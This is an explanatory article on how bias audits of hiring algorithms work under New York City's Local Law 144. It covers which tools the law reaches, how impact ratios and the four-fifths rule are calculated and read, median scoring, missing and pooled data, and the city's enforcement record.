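# Ayesha Gulley on how to conduct bias audits of hiring algorithms

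## Gulley's work and deciding whether an audit is required

A bias audit of a hiring algorithm compares the results that the software gives applicants of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. Employers use such software to score video interviews, rank résumés and mark game-like tests of ability. New York City was the first place in the world to make these audits compulsory. Since 5 July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which prohibits employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. Ayesha Gulley, an AI policy specialist, has written with several colleagues about what the law requires of employers and where it falls short.

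Gulley works at Holistic AI, a London company that audits algorithms. The company lists her as a policy product manager, and she has also been a senior policy associate there. Before that, she worked for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, advising policymakers on encryption. She has a bachelor's degree in law from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a master's in public administration, focused on technology policy, from University College London.

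Her writing on bias audits is co-authored. In May 2023, Hilliard, Kachra and Gulley (2023) compared New York City's law with a New Jersey bill in *A Comparison of NYC and New Jersey’s Bias Audit Mandates*. That December, in *The argument for holistic AI audits*, a post for the OECD's website on AI policy, Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley (2023) argued that auditors should look at a company's procedures as well as its system's results. The fullest treatment is *Bias audit laws*, a September 2024 law journal article in which Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2024) asked how far such laws prevent bias. Gulley wrote it with Airlie Hilliard (the first author), Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim.

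All four gave Holistic AI as their affiliation, and the company sold the service that the article discusses. Holistic AI's *NYC Bias Audits* (2023), a case study on the British government's website, describes a commercial platform that calculates the figures the law requires and produces the summary for publication. The package also includes help with drafting notices to candidates. The May 2023 comparison ends by inviting readers to contact the company. The journal article nevertheless declares no conflict of interest. Its authors criticise the audits that Local Law 144 requires, but the wider laws and deeper audits they favour would also bring an auditing company more work.

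These audits are meant to detect adverse impact, also known as disparate impact, which occurs when a procedure that is neutral on its face produces substantially worse outcomes for a protected group. Hilliard and colleagues illustrate the danger with a résumé screener that Amazon built and then scrapped. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés from applicants for technical jobs, most of them men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon noticed the fault before it put the tool into use. Had the tool been used, a single rejected applicant could not have detected the fault, because the pattern shows only when someone compares outcomes across groups.

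### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) to screen candidates for a job or employees for promotion. The City Council passed it in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, then spent more than a year writing the detailed rules and twice put off the starting date. Hilliard and colleagues reduce the final rules to four steps:

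1. Find an auditor who is independent of the employer and of the tool's vendor.
2. Supply the data: the tool's outputs, together with each applicant's sex and race or ethnicity.
3. Calculate an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's rate of success divided by that of the most successful group.
4. Publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The second step has conditions that affect when an employer needs a new audit. The data should come from real use of the tool. A vendor may pool several clients' records and commission one audit for all of them, but an employer can rely on that audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. An audit may use test data, which might come from paid volunteers who take the assessment, only if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. In one of DCWP's examples, an agency has used a tool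 for six months, relying on an audit that is now ten months old. The agency needs a new audit once that one is twelve months old. Because six months of records are too few on their own, it may combine them with other employers' records or use test data. An employer with three years of sufficient records must use real data.

The employer must post the summary on the employment section of its website, or provide a clearly labelled link to it there, and keep it up for at least six months after last using the tool. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice can be a web page, a line in the job posting, a letter or an e-mail, and must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. The employer must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, but does not have to provide one.

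These steps don't include a pass mark. In one of DCWP's sample audits, the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, far below the federal rule-of-thumb warning line of 0.80, but the hypothetical employer has still met its duty to audit. Other discrimination law still applies, and Local Law 144 expressly preserves a candidate's right to sue.

### Which tools the law covers

An employer deciding whether it needs an audit has to look first at the software and then at how it uses it. The software must produce a prediction or classification, such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation. A computer must also have worked out, at least in part, which inputs matter and how much. A filter whose criteria and weights a recruiter wrote by hand would therefore seem to fall outside the audit requirement, as do spreadsheets, junk-mail filters and programs that only transcribe interviews.

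The May 2023 comparison is out of date on this point. Hilliard, Kachra and Gulley quote a further condition, that the developer must have refined the model by cross-validation or with training and testing data. New York City's final rules do not include this condition, and an employer that relied on it could wrongly conclude that its tool was exempt. The 2024 article gives the correct definition.

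The law covers a tool that only sorts résumés for interview, even though a person makes the final choice. But it defines a "candidate" as someone who has applied for a specific position, which appears to leave out software that searches for people who have not yet applied. Hilliard and colleagues report from DCWP's published answers that the law covers jobs located in the city at least part of the time, remote jobs attached to an office there, and employment agencies in the city. A fully remote company with no New York office may not be covered.

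Most of the argument is about how the employer uses the output. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and DCWP's rules narrow that phrase to three situations: the output is the only factor in the decision, it carries more weight than any other single factor, or the employer uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. If an employer combines a software score weighted at 40 per cent with an interview and a work sample at 30 per cent each, the tool needs an audit. If each counts for a third, it does not, unless the employer also lets the score override the rest. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out the odd result that two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties. They also found employers whose websites said they did not rely solely on such tools, which addresses only the first situation.

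Hilliard and colleagues argue that these tests leave many employers outside the law's scope, a narrowing they call "seemingly deliberate". Vendors design many hiring tools to support a recruiter's judgement, so an employer can say, often with some plausibility, that the score was one consideration among several. DCWP's history of the rules partly supports the charge that the narrowing was deliberate. The agency revised the definition of an AEDT in its second draft "to ensure greater focus", but widened the definition of the technology in the final version.

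### How many employers have published audits

Few audits are in public view, which is consistent with the argument about scope. Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to act as job seekers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The employers were a random sample from a list of 511, which included leading internship providers and companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The search and some follow-up e-mails to employers produced 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both.

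Hilliard and colleagues misreport this study in their 2024 article. They give the number of audit reports as 8 instead of 18, and they place the search in the first week of enforcement, though it began more than three months after enforcement did. The date may come from a pilot, for which Wright and colleagues started collecting specimen reports a week after the law took effect. Hilliard and colleagues' point still holds, since 18 out of 391 is under 5 per cent.

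The low figure is much harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website. The employer may not use an AEDT, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may be waiting for an auditor, or may have had the audit done and withheld the results. It may notify candidates by post or e-mail, which the students would not have seen because they submitted no applications. Or the documents may be online in a place where nobody finds them. Some of these are violations and others are lawful, and an outsider cannot tell which applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nobody can calculate a rate of non-compliance from these data, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had a duty to publish.

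Some evidence supports two of the explanations. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' e-mails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which fits the argument about scope, although an employer in breach would have reason to say the same. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These clients may have thought that a published ratio below 0.80 could help a plaintiff or a federal investigator, and that the city's fine would be cheaper. The evidence supports the statement by Hilliard and colleagues in the body of their article that the cause cannot be determined, but not the claim in their conclusion that the shortage of audits is due more to loopholes than to disobedience.

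### Penalties and enforcement

The fine for a first violation, and for any other on the same day, is at most $500. Each later violation costs between $500 and $1,500. Hilliard and colleagues consider an employer that hires graduates once a year and runs its tool on five business days, with no audit and no notice to candidates. That makes two violations a day, so the employer would owe up to $500 for each of the two on the first day and up to $1,500 for each of the eight on the following days, or at most $13,000 in total. They suggest, without giving a price, that an audit might cost more and that a legal team might risk the fine instead. They do not condone this, and they add that damage to the employer's reputation could cost more than the fine.

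The sum depends on counting violations by the day, and Hilliard and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is the right method. The statute is fairly clear that each day of unlawful use without an audit is a separate violation. It is less clear about the missing notices, because the violation is a failure to notify "a candidate or an employee", which a tribunal could read as one violation per person. If the same employer assessed 20 people a day, that reading would give 21 violations on the first day and 84 over the next four, with a maximum penalty of $136,500. For an employer that uses its tool all year, Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500, which is $1,500 for every day.

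Employers pay no penalty unless the city enforces the law, and for two years it rarely did. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about AEDTs to 311, the city's information line, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported that DCWP received only two complaints about AEDTs in that period.

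Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a consultancy's account of the same review, that the 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have posted audits. The 17 potential problems, involving matters such as auditor independence and methodology, therefore arose among employers that had at least tried to comply, and are not evidence about the majority of employers, which had posted no audit.

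DCWP had already explained its position to the City Council. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new money for the work, and preferred an "education-first" approach. She also mentioned that few complaints had come in, but this is weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted and candidates seldom know whether the law covers the tool that assessed them. After the review, DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reading of published audits. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had written that the agency lacks the power to investigate on its own initiative,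 but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it has the power and rarely uses it. The statute does not require a complaint before the agency can bring a case, which favours the Comptroller's reading.

The agency's leadership changed in January 2026, when Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner. His first cases had little to do with hiring algorithms. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes cases about delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged illegal fees, as well as new rules on hidden hotel charges. In May a bill before the City Council proposed a separate office to take complaints about unlawful uses of AI. By October Levine had set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers,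 NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at DCWP, and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs now. Law firms have a commercial interest in giving such advice. But an employer that weighed a $13,000 fine against the price of an audit in 2024 could assume that nobody would investigate, and that assumption is less safe now.

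## Calculating impact ratios and reading them against the four-fifths rule

The auditor calculates impact ratios by dividing selection rates or scoring rates, depending on the tool. Selection rates are used for tools that sort applicants into those who go forward and those who don't, or into categories. Other tools give each applicant a score, say from 0 to 100, and leave the employer to decide how high is high enough. For these the auditor uses scoring rates, which count everyone above the median (the middle score of the whole sample) as successful.

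- Selection rate = applicants in the group whom the tool selects or moves forward ÷ all applicants in the group
- Scoring rate = applicants in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all applicants in the group
- Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women for interviews. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. The men's ratio is 1.00, and the women's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80.

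### The four-fifths rule and the courts

The women's ratio in this example is exactly 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb that treats any lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. New York City adopted the rule's calculation but not its threshold. According to Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits*, a post on the company's website, people in the field commonly apply the 0.80 threshold anyway.

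The four-fifths rule became federal policy in 1978, when four agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to settle their differences over pre-employment tests. Under the Guidelines, an employer had to validate a test, by producing technical evidence that it was related to the job, only if the test had an adverse impact. The agencies needed a quick way to identify such tests. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the 80 per cent threshold to guidance California issued in 1972. They found no official reason for the number, only an anecdotal account of a compromise between people who wanted 70 and people who wanted 90. According to that account, the drafters would have preferred a statistical test but thought it impractical for the state's enforcement staff.

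The agencies themselves wrote that the four-fifths rule "is not intended as a legal definition", and judges have mostly agreed. A plaintiff who alleges disparate impact must first show, usually with statistics, that a particular practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective, less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. An impact ratio is relevant only to the plaintiff's initial statistical showing. Even for that purpose, Raghavan and Kim write in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, a ratio below 0.80 is "neither necessary nor sufficient". Courts put more weight on tests of whether chance could explain the gap in selection rates.

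The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2 per cent of white applicants and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 per cent and 73 per cent. The selective employer's ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, although its hiring rates differ by only half a percentage point. The other employer's ratio is 0.81, above the threshold, despite a gap of 17 percentage points.

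Computer scientists have nevertheless turned the rule of thumb into a pass-or-fail formula, which Watkins and Chen found in popular software for testing fairness. The definition they quote counts a ratio of exactly 0.80 as disparate impact, so a program that applied it exactly would flag the result for women in the example above. The 1978 rule covers only ratios below four-fifths. Their larger objection is that the formula omits most of what a court considers, including which population is the right comparison, whether the practice caused the gap, and whether the employer can justify it. An auditor can therefore write that a ratio falls below the federal rule of thumb, but should not write that the tool discriminates or complies with discrimination law.

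### The federal retreat

Federal agencies are now abandoning the Guidelines. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), it advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the main federal law against job discrimination, that its Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that they allow liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent, which pushes employers to take race into account. In its view, courts should presume that a selection procedure is job-related, and only an irrational or arbitrary one can create liability.

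The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. But other agencies have also moved away from the Guidelines. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Labor Department repealed the contractor regulations that included them, effective 26 October, according to HR Daily Advisor, a trade publication. The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In its agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, National Law Review reported, but it appears not to have issued the rule by early December.

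An auditor in New York City still has to calculate the same ratios because the city's own rules require them. Federal investigators are now less likely to be interested in a ratio of 0.75, though it could still help a rejected applicant who sues. The opinion also makes it riskier to respond to a low ratio by changing the hiring procedure. The Office of Legal Counsel regards such a change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance of the results, even when the new procedure is neutral on its face. It cites a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had acted unlawfully by discarding a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. An employer that moved its cutoff only to lift a ratio above 0.80 could face the same objection.

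### From average scores to the median

The scoring rate was DCWP's second formula for scored tools. The first, in a draft published in September 2022, had auditors divide each group's average score by the highest group average. If a tool outputs only 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group's average score equals its selection rate, so the formula looked like a natural extension of the older one based on selection rates.

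The ratio of average scores works badly on a wider scale. Average scores of 20 and 30 give a ratio of 0.67. If the vendor adds 30 points to every score, the averages become 50 and 60 and the ratio rises to 0.83, although every applicant keeps the same rank. Holistic AI used a shift of this size to show how easily someone could raise a tool's ratio above the 0.80 threshold.

Critics also pointed to score distributions with two peaks. In Holistic AI's example, men consistently score around 50, while women score either about 25 or about 75. Both groups average 50, so the ratio is a perfect 1.00. Yet an employer that hires only the top fifth of applicants will hire almost no men.

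DCWP replaced the average with the median in December 2022 and kept the median in the final rules of April 2023. Adding points to every score no longer changes the result, and one extreme score barely affects it. But the new formula still fails on the example with two peaks. The median of the combined sample is also about 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the ratio is again 1.00.

### A test on real applicants

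In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues tried both formulas on records from a recruitment company. Hilliard and colleagues (2024) rely on this paper to criticize the median, but the two works are not independent. All four co-authors of the 2023 paper worked at Holistic AI, and two of them, Hilliard and Koshiyama, also co-wrote the 2024 article.

The company had ten machine-learning models that scored candidates from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 77,460 candidates whose gender and ethnicity they knew, so they could compare each formula with the pass rates at the company's cutoff. For one model, the impact ratios by ethnicity were as follows.

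| Group | Ratio of average scores | Split at the median | Company's cutoff of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Two or more ethnicities | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Black | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the ratio of average scores flags no group. The median flags Black candidates, and the company's cutoff flags both Black candidates and those of two or more ethnicities. Hilliard and colleagues report these findings accurately, except that they describe the ratio of average scores as a split at the mean score.

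Ten models and two characteristics gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the same groups fell below 0.80 whether the ratios were calculated at the median or at the real cutoff. In three of the other four, a disparity appeared at the cutoff but not at the median, though in one of these the difference was small, with a ratio for Black candidates of 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the cutoff. In the fourth, the ratio for Asian candidates was just below the threshold at the median, at 0.799, but was 0.91 at the cutoff.

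The pass mark and the median disagreed in four cases out of 20, but they may disagree more often at other employers. This company's pass mark lay in the middle of the scale, where Filippi and colleagues expected it to give much the same result as the median, whereas many employers select candidates from much nearer the top.

If 52 of 100 applicants in one group score above the median, and 48 of 100 in another do, the impact ratio is 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 come from the first group and 6 from the second, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.06 ÷ 0.14, or 0.43. The employer can publish the 0.92, which is the figure the law requires, without readers of the audit suspecting that the ratio for interviews is much lower.

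If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, separated by a small gap, a ratio of 0.92 at the median would fall only to about 0.84 for the top tenth. A fall to 0.43 means that the groups differ mostly among the highest scorers, which is where this employer hires.

### Why keep a standard threshold

Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold makes audits easier to interpret, because every auditor splits the scores in the same place. Without one, some employers would choose the cutoff that made their tool look best in the audit. Raghavan and Kim warn that when the legal test covers only selection rates, an employer may set its cutoff to even them out while the underlying ranking still favours one group. A fixed split also gives the auditor something to measure when a vendor's clients all use different cutoffs, or when recruiters have no cutoff and work down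 a ranked list.

The drawback is that the audit may describe a decision that no employer makes. Hilliard and colleagues point out that it can show a disparity that disappears at the employer's real cutoff, or miss one that appears there. Both happened in the recruitment company's data.

An auditor can report other figures alongside the required ones. If the employer has a fixed cutoff, the most useful addition is the impact ratio at that cutoff, and Filippi and colleagues say it is better to treat the tool as a pass-or-fail test in that case. If the cutoff varies or is unknown, the auditor can show the ratio for the top 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of applicants, as Holistic AI does in its post.

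Filippi and colleagues also propose two ways of summarising impact ratios across the whole range of cutoffs. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring proportion p of all applicants. The first summary is the average of R(p) as p runs from 0 to 1. The second is the share of that range over which R(p) is at least 0.80. For the model in the table, Black candidates had an average of 0.74, and their ratio reached 0.80 at only 33 per cent of cutoffs. Candidates of two or more ethnicities had an average of 0.83, which looks acceptable, but their ratio reached 0.80 at only 65 per cent of cutoffs.

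One weakness of these summaries is that, in their basic form, they give equal weight to an employer that rejects one applicant in ten and one that rejects nine in ten. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the cutoffs that employers are likely to use, which requires the auditor to know something about how clients hire. Neither summary has an established pass mark. The paper uses 0.80 but allows that other thresholds are possible.

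A chart of each group's scores needs no such assumptions. *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (Brown, 2026) lists score distributions among the measures an auditor might use, along with error rates, which require some evidence of who was qualified. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, advises choosing whichever measure is most defensible for the way the employer uses the tool.

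### An audit from 2026

In March 2026, BABL AI signed an audit that used the median method on a very large scale. It examined Eightfold's Matching Model, which rates a candidate's fit for a job from zero to five stars in half-star steps. Because the output is a score, the audit used scoring rates. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) covers assessments from January 2024 to December 2025, including 10,435,471 of women and 13,381,312 of men. The scoring rate was 62.8 per cent for women and 60.5 per cent for men, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.96. Among racial and ethnic groups, Hispanic or Latino candidates had the highest rate, 67.2 per cent, and Asian candidates the lowest, 63.0 per cent, for a ratio of 0.94. The lowest ratio in the audit was 0.88, for Asian women compared with Hispanic women.

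Every group has a scoring rate above 60 per cent, which is odd because the median is supposed to split the sample in half. This is probably partly because Eightfold counts candidates who scored "at or above" the median, while the usual formula, which Brown also gives, counts only those above it. With only eleven possible ratings, many candidates must tie. Eightfold also calculates the median from what it calls the full population, and if that includes people who did not declare their sex or race, their scores will have shifted it.

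Counting candidates who score exactly at the median as successes can raise the impact ratios. If, hypothetically, these candidates made up 20 percentage points of each group's scoring rate, not counting them as successes would lower the rate for Asian women from 62.1 to 42.1 per cent and for Hispanic women from 70.5 to 50.5 per cent. The ratio between the two rates would fall from 0.88 to 0.83.

Eightfold reports the disparate impact result as a "PASS", based on the 0.80 threshold and not on Local Law 144. Brown writes that a ratio below 0.80 does not automatically mean a violation. A ratio above 0.80 does not rule one out either. An employer that interviews only candidates with four or more stars would need the ratios at that cutoff, which it cannot work out from a split at the median.

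## Handling missing data, small groups and combined categories

Eightfold's ratios describe only the candidates who declared their sex or race. In the same audit, Eightfold reported another 75.0 million records with no known gender, about three-quarters of the total, and 85.6 million with no known race or ethnicity, about 85 per cent. Local Law 144 allows auditors to leave out such records and very small groups, and to use records from other employers. Any of these choices can change the result.

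### Which data an auditor may use

An auditor may use the employer's own records or records pooled from several employers. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the published summary to explain where the data came from. If the auditor used test data, the summary must also explain why, and how the data was generated and obtained.

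The rules don't define a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), leaves that judgement to the auditor. The agency sets no standards for test data and doesn't restrict the period or region that real records cover, although the audit should explain any limits on either. But an employer that never asked applicants their race cannot use software to infer it, for example from their names.

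Employers can recruit people for test data quickly through online panels, according to a post by Holistic AI, and these people also state their sex and race. For real and test data alike, the auditor needs these categories:

- Sex: male and female, with an optional "other" category.
- Race/ethnicity: Asian; Black or African American; Hispanic or Latino; Native American or Alaska Native; Pacific Islander, including Native Hawaiian; White; and people of more than one race.

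The "Hispanic or Latino" category includes people of any race, and the other six categories exclude anyone in it. The auditor must also combine each sex with each race or ethnicity, which adds 14 groups and brings the total to 23. The categories come from a federal reporting form, and the definitions Holistic AI quotes from it count people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as White. A tool could therefore disadvantage Arab applicants without this appearing in the required figures.

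### Pooled records and test data

In *Auditing the Audits*, a June 2025 conference paper, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined every Local Law 144 audit they could find. The city keeps no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites. They also compared their list with those of other researchers. Some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. They dropped one report that disappeared before they could check their data against it.

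By early November 2024 the researchers had 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job separately. Holistic AI, where Gulley works, had conducted the audits in a fifth of the reports. Three-quarters of the reports used real records and 16 per cent used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the other 9 per cent used.

When audits used pooled records, the researchers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found identical results in audits posted by different companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, which all used tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling may explain the duplicates, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

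Pooling can hide a problem at a single employer. Suppose a vendor's other clients supply records on 9,900 men and 9,900 women, with selection rates of 50 and 48 per cent. A small employer adds records on 100 men and 100 women, of whom the tool selected 50 men and 30 women. The impact ratio for women at that employer is 0.60, but the pooled ratio is 0.96, and the employer may publish the pooled figure. Auditors at the firm BNH.AI, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the rules set no minimum for an employer's share of the pool. The employers also don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

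Some of the test data that Gerchick and colleagues found had no apparent connection to the tool. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, which tends to give every group a similar scoring rate no matter how biased the real tool is. In another, the data produced exactly equal selection rates for all groups.

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) describes a more elaborate substitute for real data in an audit of Eightfold's AI Interviewer, which questions candidates aloud and scores the transcript. Eightfold had too little real data on race, so it used language models to play the candidates. The models adopted 12 personas, such as "anxious" and "evasive", and only the candidate's name indicated race. Each of the seven racial and ethnic groups had 238 synthetic candidates, and the impact ratios ranged from 0.96 to 1.00.

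A test like this can show whether the software reacts to names. It provides little evidence about adverse impact, which can arise when a neutral criterion is applied to groups with real differences, for instance in work history or manner of speaking. BABL AI warned in its opinion letter that real interviews might differ from the synthetic ones, but it still rated the disparate impact section a pass.

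### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Hilliard and colleagues describe removing applicants with missing demographic data as part of the audit process, provided the summary discloses the removal. They don't examine how much it can affect the ratios.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women. It also selects 60 of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. The published audit would leave out those who did not state their sex and give women a ratio of 0.90. The table shows what the ratio would be if the auditor knew their sex.

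| The 200 unknown applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50.0% | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| 100 men and 100 women, 30 selected from each | 46.0% | 42.0% | 0.91 |
| The 60 selected are men, the 140 rejected are women | 56.5% | 33.3% | 0.59 |
| The 60 selected are women, the 140 rejected are men | 37.0% | 52.2% | 1.00 |

In the last row, the disadvantage falls on men, whose ratio is 0.71. The last two rows are extremes, and missing data is unlikely to divide so neatly, but it is seldom random either. The auditors at BNH.AI explain that many employers are more likely to have demographic data for candidates who reached an interview or were hired, because of when they ask for it. Rejected applicants are then more likely to be left out of the audit.

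If rejected applicants are less likely than selected ones to have their sex recorded, the ratio can rise even when rejected men and women are equally likely to leave the question blank. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80. If half the rejected applicants of each sex have no recorded sex, the auditor sees 50 selected out of 75 men and 40 out of 70 women. The rates become 67 per cent for men and 57 per cent for women, and the ratio rises to 0.86.

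In the sample that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83 per cent of audits reported missing sex or race data for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated a range for each published ratio. If x applicants have unknown demographics, a group's selection rate must lie between these two values:

- Lowest rate = selected members of the group ÷ (all known members + x)
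- Highest rate = (selected members of the group + x) ÷ (all known members + x)

The lowest rate assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them, and the highest assumes that it selected them all. The researchers divided both by the published rate of the most successful group. For the women in the table, the resulting ratios range from 0.60 to 1.27. The true minimum is slightly lower, at 0.59, because the method holds the men's rate fixed.

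On this calculation, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. The figure fell to 28 per cent under a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Both figures describe what is possible, so neither is an estimate of how many tools have an adverse impact. The researchers thought that both the milder assumption and the assumption that all the missing applicants come from one group were unlikely to hold in practice.

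Even as published, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. All of these ratios were for race or for race and sex combined.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish such ranges, along with the selection rate among applicants of unknown sex or race. That rate is easy to calculate and can serve as a warning that the people left out of the audit fared differently from those in it. In the example above, it is 30 per cent, against 47.5 per cent for everyone else. They also object to auditors declaring that a tool has "passed" when most of the demographic data is missing. They cite BABL AI's earlier audits of Eightfold's Matching Model, and the model received another pass in 2026.

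### Groups too small to measure

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 white applicants and 3 of 10 Native American applicants. The rates are 40 and 30 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.75. If the tool had selected one more Native American applicant, the ratio would have been 1.00.

Airlie Hilliard, the first author of the 2024 article, had addressed this problem earlier with Lindsay Levine. Hilliard and Levine (2023), in *Overcoming Small Sample Sizes When Identifying Bias*, a guide published by Holistic AI, warn that the four-fifths rule gives false alarms when groups are small and can disagree with a test of statistical significance. The usual test is the two-standard-deviation test. It measures the gap between two selection rates against the variation that chance would produce:

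z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the tool treated the groups alike, z would be above 2 or below −2 only about one time in twenty. A tool can pass either this test or the four-fifths rule and fail the other.

| | Group with the lower rate | Group with the higher rate | Impact ratio | z |
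|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 3 of 10 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Large groups | 4,700 of 10,000 (47%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 0.94 | 4.2 |

Chance could easily explain the gap in the first row, which fails the four-fifths rule, but is very unlikely to explain the gap in the second, which passes. Auditors should report both the ratio, which measures the size of a gap, and z, which measures the strength of the evidence for it.

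A low z doesn't show that the tool is unbiased, though. With only ten Native American applicants, z would pass 2 only if the tool rejected all of them. The formula is also only approximate for a group that small, so an exact test is safer.

DCWP allows an auditor to omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The summary must still give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection or scoring rate. Hilliard and Levine trace the 2 per cent threshold to federal guidance that employers need to analyse adverse impact only for groups that make up at least 2 per cent of the labour force. They recommend a higher share, 5 to 10 per cent of the sample, for a meaningful analysis.

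Hilliard and Levine describe two alternatives to exclusion. The auditor can merge small groups, for example by putting Pacific Islanders and Native Americans into an "other" category, but the merged group may still be too small, and a problem affecting only one of the original groups becomes harder to find. The auditor can also calculate every ratio and mark those based on few people with an asterisk. They think this second option follows the rules more closely, since DCWP's examples keep small groups separate. It also gives readers the most information. Merging can't replace the required figures for any group above 2 per cent, because DCWP says the calculations must include every such group.

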